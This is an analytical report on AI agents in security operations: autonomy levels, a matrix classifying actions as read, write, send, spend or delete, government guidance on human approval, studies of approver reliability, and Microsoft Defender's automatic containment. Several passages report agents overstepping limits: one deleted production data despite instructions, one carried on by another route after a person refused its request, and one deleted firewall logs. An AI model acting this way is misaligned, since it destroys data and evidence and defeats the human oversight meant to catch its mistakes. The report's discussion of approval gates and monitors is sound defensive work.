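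Another vendor's scheme, *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* (Shuja, 2026), instead grades a SOC partly by the share of incidents that software resolves without a person. It proposes 20 to 50% for Level 3 and 70 to 90% for Level 4. A percentage counts all incidents equally, so thousands of routine phishing reports can outweigh the few cases that involve a critical server. The scheme also assigns each system the lowest level it reaches on any of four measures. A system allowed to make Level 3 decisions under Level 1 oversight is therefore rated Level 1, which makes a powerful, poorly supervised system look harmless.

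### What a level can tell a manager

Defining the levels helps with staffing because it makes clear when a person gets involved. Under the model by Mohsin and colleagues, a SOC at Level 2 needs someone available to approve actions, and one at Level 3 needs someone who can notice a bad action and reverse it. Reavis expects oversight to grow with autonomy, although the formula H = 1 − A might suggest that people would have less work. In Reavis's scheme, a Level 1 system might need a yearly review, while a Level 4 system might need weekly reviews and continuous monitoring.

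A level can also mark an upper limit. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that runs IT services, grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. Under that rule, an agent that recommends 99 actions and carries out one on its own is graded on that one. The grade is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show how the agent handles the other 99.

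An agent's autonomy level does not establish whether a particular action is safe to delegate, because Level 3 authority could cover one laptop or a server that hosts dozens of virtual machines. Gartner blames many failures on organizations that confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access. Reavis argues that a rule confining an agent to test systems means little if the agent's credentials also work on live systems.

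A single level cannot cover a whole SOC, and most of these schemes allow for this. SRA advises against moving every type of alert to the same level, and Reavis asks whether one agent should have Level 3 authority for some actions and Level 1 for others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a maximum level for each class of action and reserves Level 3 for reversible actions with limited consequences. The Security Autonomy Matrix takes a similar approach. For a manager deciding how much isolation authority to delegate, a rule such as "may isolate up to 20 employee laptops an hour without approval, but no servers" is more useful than any level.

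## The Security Autonomy Matrix and the reversibility of each action

In August 2026 Lenny Zeltser, known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, proposed a table for recording decisions about how much autonomy to give AI agents. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* has a row for each workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, what harm remains possible, and what will trigger a review of the decision.

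In the sample row for endpoint isolation, the agent may query data without approval but needs an analyst's approval for each isolation. The on-call incident-response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. The remaining risk is that the agent cuts off a machine the business depends on, so every isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release a machine within minutes. The row also states what track record would justify giving the agent more autonomy and when its authority expires.

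### Five classes of action

Zeltser uses five autonomy levels, L0 to L4, much like those of Mohsin and colleagues. But the agent as a whole has no level. A security leader sets one for each class of action in the workflow:

- Read: the agent queries data such as logs, tickets and mailboxes. A wrong read changes nothing, though it can expose sensitive data.
- Write: the agent changes something that it can also change back.
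- Send: the agent communicates with anyone outside the team that runs it. Nobody can unsend a message.
- Spend: the agent commits money, credits or cloud quota, and may use up a budget before anyone looks.
- Delete: the agent removes something, or destroys a state that staff can recover only by rebuilding it or using a saved copy.

An agent that cleans up phishing mail might therefore read mailboxes at L4 but delete messages only at L2, with a person approving each deletion. The Cloud Security Alliance's earlier *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also separates reading from writing, but its write category includes deletion. A manager may be willing to let an agent edit tickets but not delete them.

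Some commands belong to several classes. A command that disables a supplier's account and notifies the supplier is both a write and a send, and the lower of the two autonomy levels applies. Zeltser classifies a playbook by the effects of its steps. If nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should inspect and approve each run.

### Telling a write from a delete

An action is a write if the agent could undo every change the action makes inside the system. The agent must be able to do this in the same system, with the authority it already has and without a copy that someone saved beforehand. A single change that the agent could not undo this way makes the action a delete.

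Isolating a laptop is a write, because the agent can reconnect it through the same EDR product. Purging mail is a delete, because only a saved copy can restore the message. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because recovery depends on the copy in quarantine. Killing a process is a delete too, because restarting the program doesn't restore what was in its memory.

Zeltser doesn't let a safeguard change an action's class. Otherwise, a team could relabel any dangerous action by adding a recovery tool, and the row would no longer show what the agent can do. The label would also be wrong if someone had misconfigured the quarantine or if a message staff needed had already expired from it.

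A leader may still reasonably raise the phishing agent's autonomy to L3 for routine removals if the agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine. The matrix row then lists the delete as running without approval and the quarantine as its safeguard, so a reviewer knows to check the quarantine.

The test is stricter than some of Zeltser's own examples. Zeltser classifies editing a ticket as a write, and changing its status from "open" to "closed" clearly is one. But overwriting the description is a delete under the test, because the agent needs a saved copy of the old text to restore it.

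The result also depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that may isolate laptops but not release them fails the test, so the same isolation is classed as a delete. An organization might withhold the release permission so that an intruder who took over the agent could not reconnect compromised machines. The classification would make this sensible precaution look like an increase in danger.

### Eleven actions compared

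Zeltser uses a separate gate decision, not the action's class, to determine whether an action needs approval. The gate weighs blast radius against reversibility. The table applies the write/delete test and the gate measures to common response actions. Zeltser doesn't classify session revocation, address blocking or device wiping, so their classes here come from applying the test. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone notices the mistake.

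| Action | Class | Who a mistake hurts | How staff undo it | How long that takes | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Write | Its user | Release it through the EDR product | Minutes, or hours if someone must visit it | Working time; evidence in memory survives unless the laptop restarts |
| Isolate a domain controller | Write | Everyone who relies on it to sign in | Release it through the EDR product | Minutes to hours | Business missed during the interruption; evidence in memory survives |
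| Disable a user | Write | The account's owner | Enable the account again | Minutes | Working time; no evidence in memory |
| Disable a service account | Write | Everyone who relies on its programs | Enable it and restart failed programs | Minutes to hours, or days if its password must change | Failed jobs; memory of any program that crashes |
| Revoke sessions | Delete | The account's owner | The owner signs in again | Minutes | The old sessions, perhaps unsaved work |
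| Block a shared address | Write | Users of every harmless site there | Remove the block | Minutes | Orders and messages that failed; no evidence in memory |
| Kill a process | Delete | The program's users | Start the program again | Seconds to minutes | Unsaved work and evidence in the program's memory |
| Quarantine a file | Delete | Users of the file on every affected computer | Restore it on each computer | Minutes per computer | Memory of the stopped program; sometimes the file |
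| Purge mail | Delete | The recipients | Restore a saved copy | Minutes to hours, or never without a copy | The message, if no copy exists; no evidence in memory |
| Delete a firewall rule | Delete | Everyone whose traffic it allowed or protected | Recreate the rule | Minutes with a copy, hours without | Failed connections, or whatever an intruder did meanwhile |
| Wipe a device | Delete | Its user, or everyone a server supports | Reinstall it and restore a backup | Hours to days | Data since the last backup; evidence on disk and in memory |

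Evidence in memory is a good reason to isolate a computer before doing anything else to it. CISA points out that responders can freeze the computer's processes and take a forensic copy during isolation. Its guidance on suspicious processes is to disconnect the computer first and kill a process only if remediation can't begin otherwise. An agent that can isolate computers but not kill processes can therefore do the more urgent part of the job. However, isolation doesn't stop malware that needs no further instructions from its operator. Ransomware can keep encrypting the laptop it is already on, and killing the process may then be worth the lost evidence.

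Undoing an isolation can also destroy evidence. If a computer stays isolated after staff try to release it, the security company Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* suggests restarting it, which clears its memory. If that fails on a Windows machine, someone has to copy Microsoft's release script to the machine and run it as an administrator. The script works only on that machine and, according to Microsoft, expires after three days.

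File quarantine is much easier to order than to undo. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file*, a single command can quarantine a file on up to 1,000 computers, but an administrator restores it by running a command on each one. At two minutes per computer, restoring 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. The restore command also restores every other custom-blocked file that the product quarantined on that computer in the past 30 days, so staff who restore a harmless program could release a malicious one with it. Some files from network folders may be unrecoverable because the computer no longer has the credentials to reach them.

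Revoking sessions is a deletion with mild consequences. Microsoft's command invalidates refresh tokens and browser cookies, which the agent cannot restore, but the user can get new ones by signing in.

That classification can delay the agent's response to a stolen account. In its emergency instructions, Microsoft (2026) tells administrators to disable the account and then revoke its sessions, which combines a write with a delete. If the organization allows writes at L3 but deletes only at L2, the whole response waits for approval, even though some thieves finish within five minutes. A separate row for stolen accounts, with a higher level for revoking sessions, would avoid the delay.

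Zeltser splits the removal of a firewall rule into two steps. The agent may turn off a rule that has gone unused for 90 days, which is a write, and an engineer approves its permanent deletion later. The sample row mentions the risk of breaking an application that depends on the rule. But some rules block traffic, and turning one off can let in an intruder that turning it back on won't remove.

### The same action on a different target

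A domain controller checks the sign-ins of people and computers across a Windows domain. An agent isolates a domain controller with the same command it uses for a laptop, and both actions are writes. The effect may be small if a second controller can take over. If the company has only one, staff may be unable to sign in to the systems they need, including those they would use to investigate the attack.

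Vendors treat such machines differently from laptops. When Microsoft's software automatically contains a domain controller, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic so that the server can keep working. Trend Micro's *Isolate Endpoint Task* recommends excluding critical computers from certain response actions. Trend Micro also lets administrators keep chosen traffic flowing to an isolated DNS server, proxy or VPN router. Leaving some traffic open reduces the disruption, but an attacker on the server may be able to use it.

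The effects of disabling an account also depend on who or what uses it. An employee who loses access will probably call the help desk within minutes. If the agent disables a service account, which programs use to sign in, nobody may notice until the morning after a nightly backup fails. Staff can quickly enable the account again if the alert was false, but if an attacker has its password, they must first change it and update every program that uses it. Mandiant's *Step by Step Through Enterprise Password Resets* warns that resets for service and application accounts need particular planning.

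Blocking an internet address can affect people who have nothing to do with the attack. Cato Networks (2024) describes a hosting company's address where harmless and harmful websites shared a server, so an agent that blocked it would have cut off both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Bulletproof Defense*, joint government guidance on hosting companies that shelter criminals, urges defenders to weigh the effect on legitimate infrastructure before filtering addresses. It also notes that these hosts rotate through addresses. A block may therefore stay in place after the harmful site has moved, and at a shared address it would then affect only the harmless sites.

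A row that allows "write at L3" should therefore also name the permitted targets, and the security tool should enforce that limit. Microsoft grants the right to isolate computers by device group, so an organization could give its agent an account that can isolate employee laptops but not servers. Zeltser recommends a separate identity for each workflow, because an agent with a single identity could use the permissions of its most permissive row in every workflow.

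### Limits on number and rate

Suppose a faulty detection rule makes an agent isolate 20 laptops at once, and one person at the help desk needs 10 minutes to check and release each. The first user waits 10 minutes and the last waits 200. In total, the 20 users lose 35 hours. If the same 20 mistakes had happened on different days, each user would have lost 10 minutes, for a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes.

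In general, if each release takes m minutes, n mistakes at once cost the users

m × n(n + 1) / 2

minutes, compared with m × n if they happen separately. Doubling the number of simultaneous mistakes roughly quadruples the lost time. If the 20 laptops belong to the payroll department on payday, the company has an outage, although every isolation was small and reversible.

Zeltser's sample row would eventually let the agent isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only after high-confidence detections. That limit works if the faulty rule puts all 20 laptops in one incident, but if it opens a separate incident for each, the agent can isolate all of them without reaching the limit. An hourly limit across all incidents would close that gap, but five an hour still adds up to 40 in an eight-hour shift if nobody releases any. The organization should also cap how many computers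 the agent can keep isolated at one time, with a lower cap for small teams that do essential work.

Limits can help real attackers too. If ransomware reaches 50 laptops and the agent stops after isolating five, 45 remain connected. An attacker might also trigger alerts on five unimportant laptops first to use up the limit. When the agent reaches its limit, it should immediately page someone who can approve the remaining isolations as a batch, since 45 separate requests would waste time.

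The software that carries out the isolations should count them. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that rate limits tuned to human activity may react too slowly to agents, and recommends preventive controls that run at the point of action. Here, the software would refuse the sixth request whatever the agent had concluded. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop at five offers much less protection. If several agents can isolate computers, they need a shared count.

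Vendors' maximums are a poor guide to how much disruption a business can tolerate. Microsoft advises containing no more than 100 devices at a time, because containing more may slow the computers that block traffic to and from them. An agent could contain every laptop at a company with 60 employees without exceeding that limit.

### Business losses that an undo cannot repair

The main weakness of the write/delete test is that it covers only the state of the system. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates the server that takes orders for an online shop. Someone notices after 40 minutes and reconnects it a minute later. The server is as it was before, so the action counts as a write. But if the shop normally takes $5,000 a minute, it has missed up to $205,000 in orders, and some of those customers will have bought elsewhere.

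Badlani and Bansal disagree about such servers. They require human involvement in isolating production machines because the business consequences may be irreversible. They also argue that reversibility depends on the environment. A company that reissues credentials automatically can easily undo a mistaken revocation, while at another company the employee has to file a support ticket and wait two business days.

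The time it takes to notice a mistake can matter more than the time it takes to undo it. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* describes a user who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes after a wrongful isolation. The release button is little help if nobody knows to press it. Microsoft lets administrators keep the classic versions of Outlook and Teams connected during isolation, which could shorten the wait by letting isolated users report the problem.

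In Zeltser's matrix, the leader chooses the approval gate separately for each workflow, because an action's class is not meant to decide who approves it. Class alone would make revoking one employee's sessions look more dangerous than isolating the only domain controller. The sample row sends every server isolation to the incident-response lead, even though isolation is a write. According to a summary of the matrix published by the SANS Institute, the agent should act alone only when staff can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads.

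This answers the objection if the leader counts lost business as damage. Isolating the order server loses business immediately, so a person should approve it even if the agent could reverse it quickly. The class is still useful for showing whether the agent can undo its own action, but it helps little with the hardest decisions, and a leader who assumes that "write" actions are safe will delegate too much.

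The gate, like the formula by Mohsin and colleagues, does not account for the harm from waiting, because blast radius and reversibility both measure the harm from a wrong action. If ransomware is encrypting a file server at 3 a.m. and the incident-response lead takes half an hour to answer, the server stays connected for that half hour under Zeltser's sample row. A company could record in the gate column how long the agent should wait for an answer about each kind of server, and what it may do if none comes.

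## The Five Eyes guidance on which actions need human approval

In Zeltser's matrix, each security leader chooses which actions wait for approval. Governments now advise on that choice too, for example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The five countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and this is their first joint guidance specifically on AI agents, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026).

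The guidance covers all kinds of language-model agents, including ones that approve purchases or answer support tickets, so a SOC has to work out for itself how the advice applies to isolating a laptop.

### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would keep agents out of most SOCs, where even the logs contain sensitive data. But the agencies also explain how to handle high-impact actions, which would be pointless if no agent ever proposed one. Their main recommendations on human approval are:

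- The system's designers or operators decide when an action needs approval. The agent does not.
- An agent may not carry out a high-impact action until a person approves it.
- People review or approve actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- The system holds any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.
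- The organization classifies actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and chooses safeguards to match.

Agents should not decide which of their actions need approval, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. Crowell & Moring mentions a company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, although it had been instructed not to guess or run destructive commands. A permission check outside the agent could have stopped the deletion.

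The agencies illustrate the danger to logs with an update agent that can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. During an intrusion, this would destroy evidence of the attacker's actions and perhaps the agent's. The agencies also recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs. This is safer than an approval gate because the agent can't delete logs even if a hurried approver allows it.

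The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and requiring human approval as well before a high-stakes one. Agreement among agents may be worth little if they all run on the same model and read the same misleading log.

The classification by impact, likelihood and reversibility has no scores or cutoffs, so two companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same server. It also leaves out the harm from waiting. The agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. That works well for an agent that handles invoices, where a delay mostly reduces efficiency, but in a SOC a delay also gives an attacker more time.

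CISA has since warned, in a November 30 alert, that AI attack tools let intruders work faster and target more organizations (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). But defenders can't simply copy the attackers' methods, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker who accidentally crashes a company's server may lose one opportunity, while a defender who does so has caused an outage.

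The joint guidance recommends practices and is not legally binding. In its disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general, say it is not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses. Contracts could still give it legal force. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that Congress told the US Department of Defense to base its security requirements for purchased AI on existing documents as far as feasible, and the guidance may be one of them. The firm also suggests that companies use the threat lists cited in the guidance when planning a deployment, to create a "defensible record" that they considered the risks.

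### The Australian advice on defensive AI

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, also from 2026, deals directly with security work and allows AI more autonomy. AI may run several playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" when many incidents happen at once, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI proposes containment for human responders to review. People also approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data.

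Two neighboring recommendations are hard to reconcile. The first calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and the second limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating one laptop can meet all three conditions of the second, since it affects one machine, the organization can approve it in advance, and staff can release the laptop. But isolation also changes the laptop's state, so under the first recommendation the agent would have to wait for human approval.

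A SOC could take the first recommendation literally and require approval for every change. This is the safest reading if auditors are likely to check compliance word for word. However, the second recommendation would then cover almost nothing, because every response action changes something, and actions that change nothing, such as reading a log, don't need to be reversible.

Another reading is that a playbook could isolate the laptop at once because people wrote and approved its steps, while an agent that reached the same conclusion by its own reasoning would need human approval. This fits the advice that AI should propose containment in uncertain cases. But the laptop's user loses the same working time whichever one isolates it, and an agent restricted to one listed action on one group of laptops can do little more harm than a playbook can.

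The most sensible reading is that approval in advance counts as approval, so software may carry out narrow, reversible actions from a pre-approved set. High-impact actions must still wait for a person's approval, even if staff could undo them. An agent could therefore isolate an employee's laptop at 3 a.m., but not the only domain controller. Under this reading, neither recommendation is redundant. ASD's July statement on AI agents also slightly supports it, since the statement calls for approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions" and doesn't mention state changes.

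The Australian document has a similar disclaimer, so a SOC can choose among these readings. The SOC should record its choice, because an analyst and an engineer who read the two recommendations differently may configure the same product in different ways.

### How often people catch a bad request

Requiring approval prevents mistakes only if approvers notice them. In the threshold model, h is the share of wrong actions that an approver stops, and the earlier examples set it at 1 or 0.5 without evidence. Automation bias is one reason to expect h to be less than 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

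In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured something close to h. They had 80 volunteers each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

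| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time | Implied h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.45 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.57 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.68 |
| The same facts, linked to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.76 |

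With the short description, reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organizing the same information better may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the linked screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

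In the threshold model, wrongly disconnecting the database server costs $400,000, and delay in a real attack costs $200,000. The threshold for acting without approval is 47% when h is 0.45 and 60% when h is 0.76, so improving the screen strengthens the case for keeping the approval gate.

Reviewers also rejected some safe requests, 8.3% of them with the short description and 14.2% with the linked facts. The threshold model assumes that approvers never block a right action. To drop that assumption, let b be the share of right actions they block and B the total damage when they block one. Waiting for approval in a real attack then costs (1 − b) × D + b × B on average, instead of D, and the threshold becomes

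q* = hW / (hW + (1 − b)D + bB)

If wrongly refusing to disconnect the database costs B = $1 million, the threshold is 40% with the short description and 49% with the linked facts. The better screen still favors keeping the gate, though by less than its higher h alone would suggest.

These numbers are only a rough guide to a SOC. The volunteers came from social media, only 20 people used each screen, and the requests they judged were for actions like sending files, not isolating computers.

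In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classify 16 simulated alerts with the help of an AI's recommendation. They were right 65% of the time when the dashboard showed only the AI's confidence, 71% when it gave a short written rationale, 78% when it showed what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% when it showed the confidence and let them open a rationale.

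Even with the best display, participants got almost one alert in five wrong. h can't be calculated from these error rates, because Rajhans doesn't separately report how people did when the AI was wrong. The written rationale was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, urges caution about the results because the study had so few participants.

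Trained people may resist bad AI advice better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy tasks, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real jobs.

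An experienced analyst would therefore probably approve fewer than 55% of wrongful isolations, even with a poor prompt. But half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, which gave reviewers a reason to stay alert. An analyst who has approved 200 correct isolations in a row has much less reason to suspect the next one.

### Approval under load

There seems to be no controlled study of security analysts approving containment actions under different workloads, so the evidence on workload is indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were more severe under pressure. Because the 560 assessments include cases in which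 the AI was right, the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher than 7%.

In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) argue that a reviewer's capacity falls when it matters most. Their example is a submarine technician who watches security alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices while also helping to track other ships. They propose sending people fewer low-value alerts at busy times, but present the link between surroundings and review quality as a hypothesis to test. If they are right, an h measured during a quiet period would be too high for a major intrusion, when approvals pile up and analysts are already stretched.

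For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organizations about language models. The practitioners generally rated over-reliance highest of five risks and blamed time pressure and fatigue, among other causes. A few admitted that they don't always check a model's output. One SOC manager said people come to trust a tool, skip a review because it is easier, and then keep skipping reviews.

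Most interviewees also wanted language models to err toward false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for detection, where a missed attack can be disastrous. For response actions, approvers would have to judge more wrong proposals, adding to the workload that makes them careless.

### Approving everything or approving a few things well

Requiring approval for every action can lead people who tire of the prompts to approve actions without reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. People who report problems aren't a random sample of users, so these counts don't show how common either problem is. *Let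 the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

Defenders of approval can reply that requiring it for a few well-explained actions is very different from requiring it for all of them. The results from Hossain and colleagues support the claim about explanation. There is less support for the idea that people judge more strictly just because they see fewer prompts.

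In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action approved 40.3% of the seven. When a model screened the actions first and people were asked about only ten, they approved 46.1%. A third group, who wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

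The comparison with the third group is uncertain, because those people saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. The session also involved only about two minutes of decisions, too little to produce the fatigue of a long shift. Still, if fewer prompts alone made people stricter, some sign of it should have appeared.

Participants in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. A SOC that does the same when writing its pre-approved action set will postpone most of its decisions until an incident is under way.

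The better argument for fewer approval gates is that they leave reviewers time to read good explanations. At 33 seconds each, 20 decisions a day take 11 minutes. If an agent proposed an action for even a tenth of the 4,484 alerts that an average SOC team receives, reading the requests would take more than four hours a day. Cutting the explanation would save little time per request, because reviewers spent only 17 seconds longer on the linked facts than on the short description, and most of a 15-minute approval delay would come from reaching the approver.

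A good prompt for approval to isolate a server would show what the server does, who depends on it, which evidence points to an attack, what the attacker could do next and how staff would reverse the isolation. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing whether an action is recoverable. Hossain and colleagues take the facts on their approval screen from a trusted record of events instead of the agent's account. In a SOC, this would make it harder for an attacker who had misled the agent to mislead the approver too.

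Refusing should be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting them took extra effort. A refusal should also cover the result, not just the command. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If an approver refuses to let the agent isolate an order server, the agent should not be able to cut the server off with a firewall rule instead.

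Software can do some of the checking. In a separate test, the monitor behind the linked screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, it cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the monitor and a reviewer with an h of 0.76 made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 97% of violations. In practice they would catch fewer because the reviewer relies on evidence the monitor finds.

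A SOC can estimate its own h instead of using a figure from volunteers. It could occasionally insert a proposal to isolate a machine it knows is clean, with the command disabled, and count how often analysts refuse. Conklin and colleagues recommend the related practice of making people review a sample of the cases that software would normally handle alone. If analysts approve most of the planted mistakes, the SOC should fix the prompts or send fewer of them before relying on approval to protect its servers.

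## Microsoft Defender's automatic containment of attacks

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that can cut off a computer or disable an account without human approval. It is on by default for customers who meet the technical requirements, so a company may have delegated this authority without anyone deciding to. The authority covers only containment, and people still handle investigation, cleanup and recovery.

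### From alerts to containment

Microsoft divides the process into three stages. Defender first combines related signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident. It then works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, and finally it contains them. Combining signals matters because many are weak evidence alone. An odd sign-in could come from an employee on a business trip, but the same sign-in just after a password-stealing program ran on the employee's laptop is much stronger evidence of an attack.

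At QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malware. Two detection engines raised alerts, and Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds later, according to timings Microsoft published in August 2026. Defender took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer, 14 to start the isolation playbook and 12 to complete it. A 15-minute wait for approval would have increased the total to about 17 minutes.

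Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have given the attacker time to steal passwords and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but a fast analyst might also have acted in time. At the water utility that CISA tested, staff quarantined one workstation in two minutes.

The 128 seconds also exclude any time before the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, but its list of the attacker's techniques gives the time as about 09:23. If the timeline is right, the attack may have gone unnoticed for up to 53 minutes.

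### What each action blocks

| Action | What enforces it | What it blocks | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers that run Defender | Traffic between them and the device | The device's traffic to the internet and to unprotected computers |
| Isolate a device | The device itself | Nearly all its network traffic | Its link to Defender, and any exceptions the customer has set |
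| Disable a user | The system that manages the account | Use of the account | Any other accounts the attacker has |
| Contain a user | Computers that run Defender | The account's sign-ins, file access and connections on those computers | The account itself, so email and online applications may still work |
| Contain an address | Computers that run Defender | Traffic between them and an unmanaged device's address | That device's traffic to everything else |

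Containing a device works even if the device can't run Defender, because other computers do the blocking. But trackr.live points out that it does little for a compromised laptop in a coffee shop, with no protected computers nearby. Isolation works there because the laptop blocks its own traffic. If the laptop is offline when Defender orders the isolation, Defender keeps trying for three days. After that, an administrator has to order it again.

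Containing a user does less harm than disabling the account if Defender is wrong, because the employee can probably still read email. For the same reason, it would do little against a group like SNARKY SPIDER, which steals data from online applications. Disabling the account is stronger, but some companies use software that regularly re-enables the accounts of all current employees, and Microsoft warns that this could undo the response during an attack.

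User containment can also protect a network from a computer that Defender doesn't control. In an attack that Microsoft described in 2023, intruders used a stolen account on such a computer to try to encrypt other machines remotely. Defender had already contained the account, so the protected machines weren't encrypted. The intruders tried again that day with other stolen accounts, and Defender blocked those attempts too.

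Containing an address is less precise because devices change addresses. When Microsoft introduced device containment, My TechDecisions reported that protected computers would recognize a contained device at its new address and stop blocking the old one. Tracking a device this way may be harder when Defender has only its address.

### The limits Microsoft builds in

Microsoft first runs each new detector in audit mode, which is much like shadow mode, and then releases it gradually if it meets Microsoft's quality requirements. Experts also review the system's actions after release. Microsoft sees far more rare attacks than any one customer, so it can test detectors for those attacks more thoroughly. But its tests may not show how a detector will react to a customer's unusual in-house software.

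A customer can set up something close to its own shadow mode. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, a customer can opt out of attack disruption by opening a support case and still receive the related alerts. Its staff could compare the alerts with their own decisions for a few months before opting back in, but they would have to contain every attack themselves during that time.

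Automatic isolation, which Microsoft released as a preview in May 2026, covers only workstations. trackr.live quotes this restriction from Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft repeated it in August, describing isolation as "supported today" on workstations, which does not rule out adding servers later.

The restriction protects servers less than it seems to, because Defender can still contain a server, and every protected computer then refuses to communicate with it. If an online shop's order server relies on a database on a protected computer, containing the order server could stop sales just as isolating it would.

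Defender only partially blocks some critical machines. AvivSharon explains in *Automatic attack disruption* (2025) that the partial blocking used for domain controllers also covers DNS servers, which translate names into internet addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign addresses to devices. It may not cover an order server. trackr.live advises customers to check that Defender has identified their critical machines correctly.

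iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes a time limit on automatic isolation. The limit reduces the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody notices, but it could also reconnect a compromised laptop before anyone has cleaned it. A company that relies on isolation over a weekend needs to know how long the isolation lasts.

Staff can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident's page or from a central list of actions, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Red Canary notes that a computer leaves isolation only when its Defender software next checks in, and that a computer whose VPN carries all its traffic may be unable to check in until the user disconnects the VPN. Mac and Linux users get no notice of the isolation, according to trackr.live, so they may report a broken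 network and the help desk could look for the wrong problem.

### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft says it maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, which is the share of containments that were correct. At 99%, about 100 of every 10,000 containments would be false.

A precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of containments are right, is a much stronger claim than leaving 99% of harmless activity alone. Suppose Defender examines 10 million harmless events and 9,900 attacks, and contains every attack. If it also acted on 1% of the harmless events, it would make 100,000 false containments, and only 9% of its containments would be right. To reach 99% precision, it could act on at most 100 of the harmless events, or one in 100,000.

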